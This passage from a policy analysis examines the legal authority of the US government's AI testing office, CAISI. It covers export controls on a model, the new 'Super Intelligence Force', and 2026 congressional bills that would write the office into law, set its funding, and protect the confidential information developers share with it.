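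Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the letter. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have made the case moot. The court does not appear to have ruled on the central questions.

On balance, Commerce had a plausible legal case for controlling Fable's weights and foreign employees' direct access to them, but a doubtful one for cutting off ordinary users. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds that apply to all developers. CAISI could help set those thresholds under section 22A, although only BIS could enforce them.

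### The Super Intelligence Force and the office's role by December 2026

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department.

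The president had said he would model the group on the Space Force, which Congress created by statute in 2019 as a branch of the armed forces. No comparable law established the Super Intelligence Force. It can coordinate agencies and advise the president, but any order to a company must come from an agency with the authority to issue it.

Its charter reflects this limit. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities, and the government's proper role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to improve the government's response under existing powers. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

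Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act could support compulsory reports, because it lets the commission require companies to answer questions about their business. The commission itself would have to issue the demand, for a purpose within its own statute. Its chairman could not issue one simply as a leader of the Super Intelligence Force.

The reported plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House could affect the office sooner. Under 3 U.S.C. 112, agencies may lend employees to the White House, which must reimburse the agency for their salaries for any time beyond 180 days in a fiscal year. If the three officials were lent this way starting in mid-October, NIST could have to pay their salaries until about mid-April 2027 while they worked for the White House.

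There appears to be no public order transferring the office's testing to another agency, and CAISI still lists unclassified national security evaluations among its tasks.

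## What the 2026 authorization bills would change in law

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026, would require the Secretary of Commerce to keep an AI testing office inside NIST. It would require much of what the NIST Act only permits and add a few powers, mainly over hiring and confidential information. An administration could no longer close the office on its own, but it could still keep it small, replace its director and stop it from publishing test results. As of early December 2026, neither this bill nor the two main alternatives appears to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

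H.R. 9363 would name the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee worked from a replacement text dated 22 June, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Members amended that text before voting, so the approved bill may differ in some details. The vote was 29–0, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*.

### What the bill would add to the office's work

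Most of the tasks in the bill match work that the office already does.

| Task in the bill | Current law | Effect of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate and improve the security of AI systems | Permitted | New duty |
| Set up a process for voluntary testing agreements | Permitted | New duty, and an express power to agree on classified tests |
| Evaluate American and adversaries' systems, and look for flaws and malign foreign activity | Mostly permitted, but doubtful for political influence | New duty and clearer power |
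| Support NIST's laboratories in developing voluntary standards | NIST already has a duty to advance standards | Mostly repetition |
| Assess whether developers adopt those standards | Permitted | New duty |
| Compare AI development in the United States and in adversary countries | Weak basis | New duty and clearer power |
| Define which AI systems the center covers | No equivalent | New duty |
| Take part in White House discussions of AI policy | By invitation | New right to attend |
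| Work with similar institutes abroad | Permitted for measurement | Clearer power, but no duty |
| Report to Congress every year | General duty to keep two committees informed | New, more specific duty |

The bill would settle some doubts about the office's foreign work. It covers comparisons of how AI is developing in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but not tracking which countries adopt which models. To track adoption, the director would have to rely on a clause permitting other actions necessary to the center's general aims, which include measuring risks and supporting American leadership in AI research. No clause mentions opposing foreign regulation, the most doubtful item on the office's current list, so that work would gain no clear legal basis.

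Many of the duties would apply only to "covered" AI systems. The center would have 180 days to define the term, in coordination with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A narrow definition would reduce the center's duties without any change in the law. The bill does not require the definition to match President Trump's existing category of covered frontier models.

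The bill would not give the center power to demand models from developers. The director "shall" evaluate American systems, but if a developer refused access before release, the center could meet that duty by testing the public version. The bill expressly confers no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority.

### What "shall establish" would prevent

At present, the Secretary can close the office by an internal decision. Under the bill, the Secretary "shall establish" the center in NIST within 60 days of enactment. The Secretary probably could not meet that requirement by creating the center once and abolishing it later, because the director would have continuing duties and the Secretary would have to report on the center's budget every year.

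An administration would therefore need an act of Congress to close the center, move it out of NIST, change its statutory name or drop one of its duties altogether. The government could also rely less on *Lincoln v. Vigil*, because that case concerned a program that no statute required.

The 22 June text has two apparent drafting errors. Its table of contents still uses the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also assigns the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for "Standards and Innovation", although the head of NIST is the Under Secretary for Standards and Technology. A court would probably overlook both, but Congress should correct the second because it concerns the official who has to act.

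Transformer argues that putting the office into law would help insulate it from political influence and make it hard for a hostile administration to sweep away. The second claim is right. The first is less convincing, because most of the political interventions of 2026 would still be lawful under the bill:

- The Secretary could remove a director after four days, which is how long Collin Burns lasted. The bill requires suitable experience but sets no fixed term and no grounds for removal.

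- The center could withhold its test results. The director "may" publish evaluations, as the director thinks appropriate. This would formally take the choice away from the White House, but the Secretary could replace a director who published against instructions.

- The president could give testing work to the NSA or another agency, because the bill does not make the center the government's only tester.

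The right to join White House discussions addresses one complaint about the Mythos and Fable decisions. Transformer cites a Politico report naming seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, none of them from CAISI. Under the bill, the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The director would also be entitled to join any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convened, though the president's closest advisers could still decide among themselves beforehand.

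A Secretary in 2029 who wanted the center to do as little as possible could keep a director and three analysts, approve a narrow definition of covered systems, have the center test one American and one Chinese model a year, and publish nothing. This would arguably comply with the bill. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges may order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but may not supervise how well it carries out a broad duty. A court could therefore enforce the 60-day deadline if someone with a legal injury sued, but it could do little about a center that made a weak effort to reduce misuse.

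A statute does not always deter an administration from trying to make deep cuts to an agency. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress had created by law.

### The $20 million a year

The bill would authorize $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. The annual figure is twice what Congress has recently set aside for the office, but the center would receive none of the money until Congress appropriated it.

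For example, if Congress passed the bill and then repeated its 2026 direction of "up to $10 million", NIST would have to carry out a longer list of duties with at most half the authorized $20 million. Congress could also provide more than $20 million, because a later appropriations act can exceed an authorization, although House rules let members object. The authorization would mainly give the appropriations committees a figure to work from and remove the objection that Congress had never approved the office.

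Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient". According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also supported a higher figure but did not want to delay the bill over it. Transformer's sources said instead that a House rule capping new authorizations at $20 million stopped the amendments before anyone formally offered them. Roll Call's account is more specific about what happened at the meeting, though such a rule may explain why members did not push harder for more money.

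The new section would expire five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, it would lapse in March 2032, about halfway through the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. The office could then continue under the NIST Act, but a Secretary could again close it without asking Congress.

### Experts and company secrets

The Secretary could hire up to 15 scientific, engineering and professional staff outside the usual rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. These positions would be for the center alone, unlike the 15 that all of NIST's laboratories already share.

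The limit of 15 appointments needs clearer wording. It applies to appointments "under this subsection", and the subsection also covers the center's ordinary employees, so it could be read literally as limiting the entire staff to 15. The committee evidently meant to limit only experts, since Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on "critical technical experts".

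The confidentiality clause would do more to change the office's relations with developers. Information that a company gave the director would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the center could not make it public without the company's consent. This would protect even developers that had signed only a memorandum of understanding and not a CRADA.

No federal, state, local or tribal government could use information that a company gives the center to regulate that company's related activities. If Anthropic told the center about a way around Fable's safeguards, the Commerce Department probably could not use that disclosure to impose export controls on Fable. If Amazon reported the same flaw, Anthropic would not be protected, because the clause covers only the company that supplied the information. It is unclear whether the clause covers a flaw that the center's own testers find.

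Three other gaps could cause disputes:

- A company might give the center damaging information first and then claim that no regulator may use it, even if the regulator could have obtained it another way.

- The ban on regulatory use does not mention foreign governments, although the director could share information with institutes abroad.

- The clause would expire with the rest of the section, and the bill does not say whether information supplied earlier would stay protected. The general laws on trade secrets would still apply.

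### The optional transfer study

The Secretary "may", but need not, study whether to move the center to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there. The study would also recommend changes to the center's powers and funding. The Secretary would have to send a completed study to the House Science and Senate Commerce Committees within 30 days. A study that favoured a move would not itself permit one.

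Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered placing the office in another department, such as Energy, State or the Pentagon. One reason is that Commerce's main task, promoting economic growth, may conflict with testing products for danger. The study would not have to consider these departments.

### How the Senate bill and the Great American AI Act differ

The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would write the office into a new section 22B of the NIST Act. The House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would make the office partly a regulator.

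| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Senate bill | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | In NIST | In NIST | In the Commerce Department, not necessarily in NIST |
| Special expert hiring | Up to 15 for the center | Up to 30 for all of NIST, until December 2035 | No limit |
| New rulemaking power | None | None for the center | Yes, including for fees |
| Licensing of auditors | No | No | Yes |
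| Authorized money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | No sum for the center | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Expiry of the center's section | After five years | None | After three years |

The Senate bill offers the most lasting legal protection because its section on the center has no end date. It would also make the research consortium compulsory and require the director of NIST to consult it at least quarterly.

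However, its confidentiality rule could hinder testing. Only the center and the company that supplied confidential material could access it, and other agencies could receive only combined data that did not identify the source. Read literally, the rule would stop the center from showing a developer's material to a weapons chemist at the Department of Energy.

Under the Great American AI Act draft, the center would license private organizations to audit frontier model developers. It would set the auditors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review their findings and refer suspected violations to the attorney general. A developer that broke the draft's transparency rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per day for each violation. According to Transformer, developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. If this draft became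 law, Winfree's description of the institute as a regulatory agency would be much more accurate.

The center could also charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend the money without a further appropriation. This would make it less dependent on Congress's yearly funding decisions until the section expired after three years.

The draft bars governments from regulating a company or evaluator using information that it gave the center. But the center would need audit findings to discipline auditors and to refer developers for enforcement. Congress would have to exempt those findings from this ban for the licensing system to work properly.

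A newer bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make government review mandatory but assign it to the NSA. MeriTalk reported that developers would have to provide covered models before release for a 30-day evaluation, which the government could extend by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, unless the government missed its deadline.

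### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The committee's vote is the last known step for the AI Security and Innovation Act. Modern Action, a bill-tracking website, listed no later action in August.

Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced the Senate bill on 26 February, according to Young's office (*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). No committee appears to have approved it. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June to gather comments before formally introducing it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. By July, Transformer gave the draft almost no chance in this Congress because most Democrats objected to its limits on state AI laws.

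Trahan and Obernolte also have a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one.

There is no known attempt to attach any of the three bills on the office to the annual defense bill. Lau and colleagues describe a push in November to add technology provisions to that bill, but the push concerned exports of AI chips to China.

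Two earlier bills won committee approval in 2024 but did not become law. In September, the House Science Committee passed a bill to establish the office, with endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, 2024). The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of Young and Cantwell's bill by voice vote, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

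Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that putting CAISI into law was an important part of the administration's AI agenda, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. But he wanted the office to focus on standards, which is narrower than the testing role in Obernolte's bill.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, could become its chair, which may improve the Senate bill's prospects.
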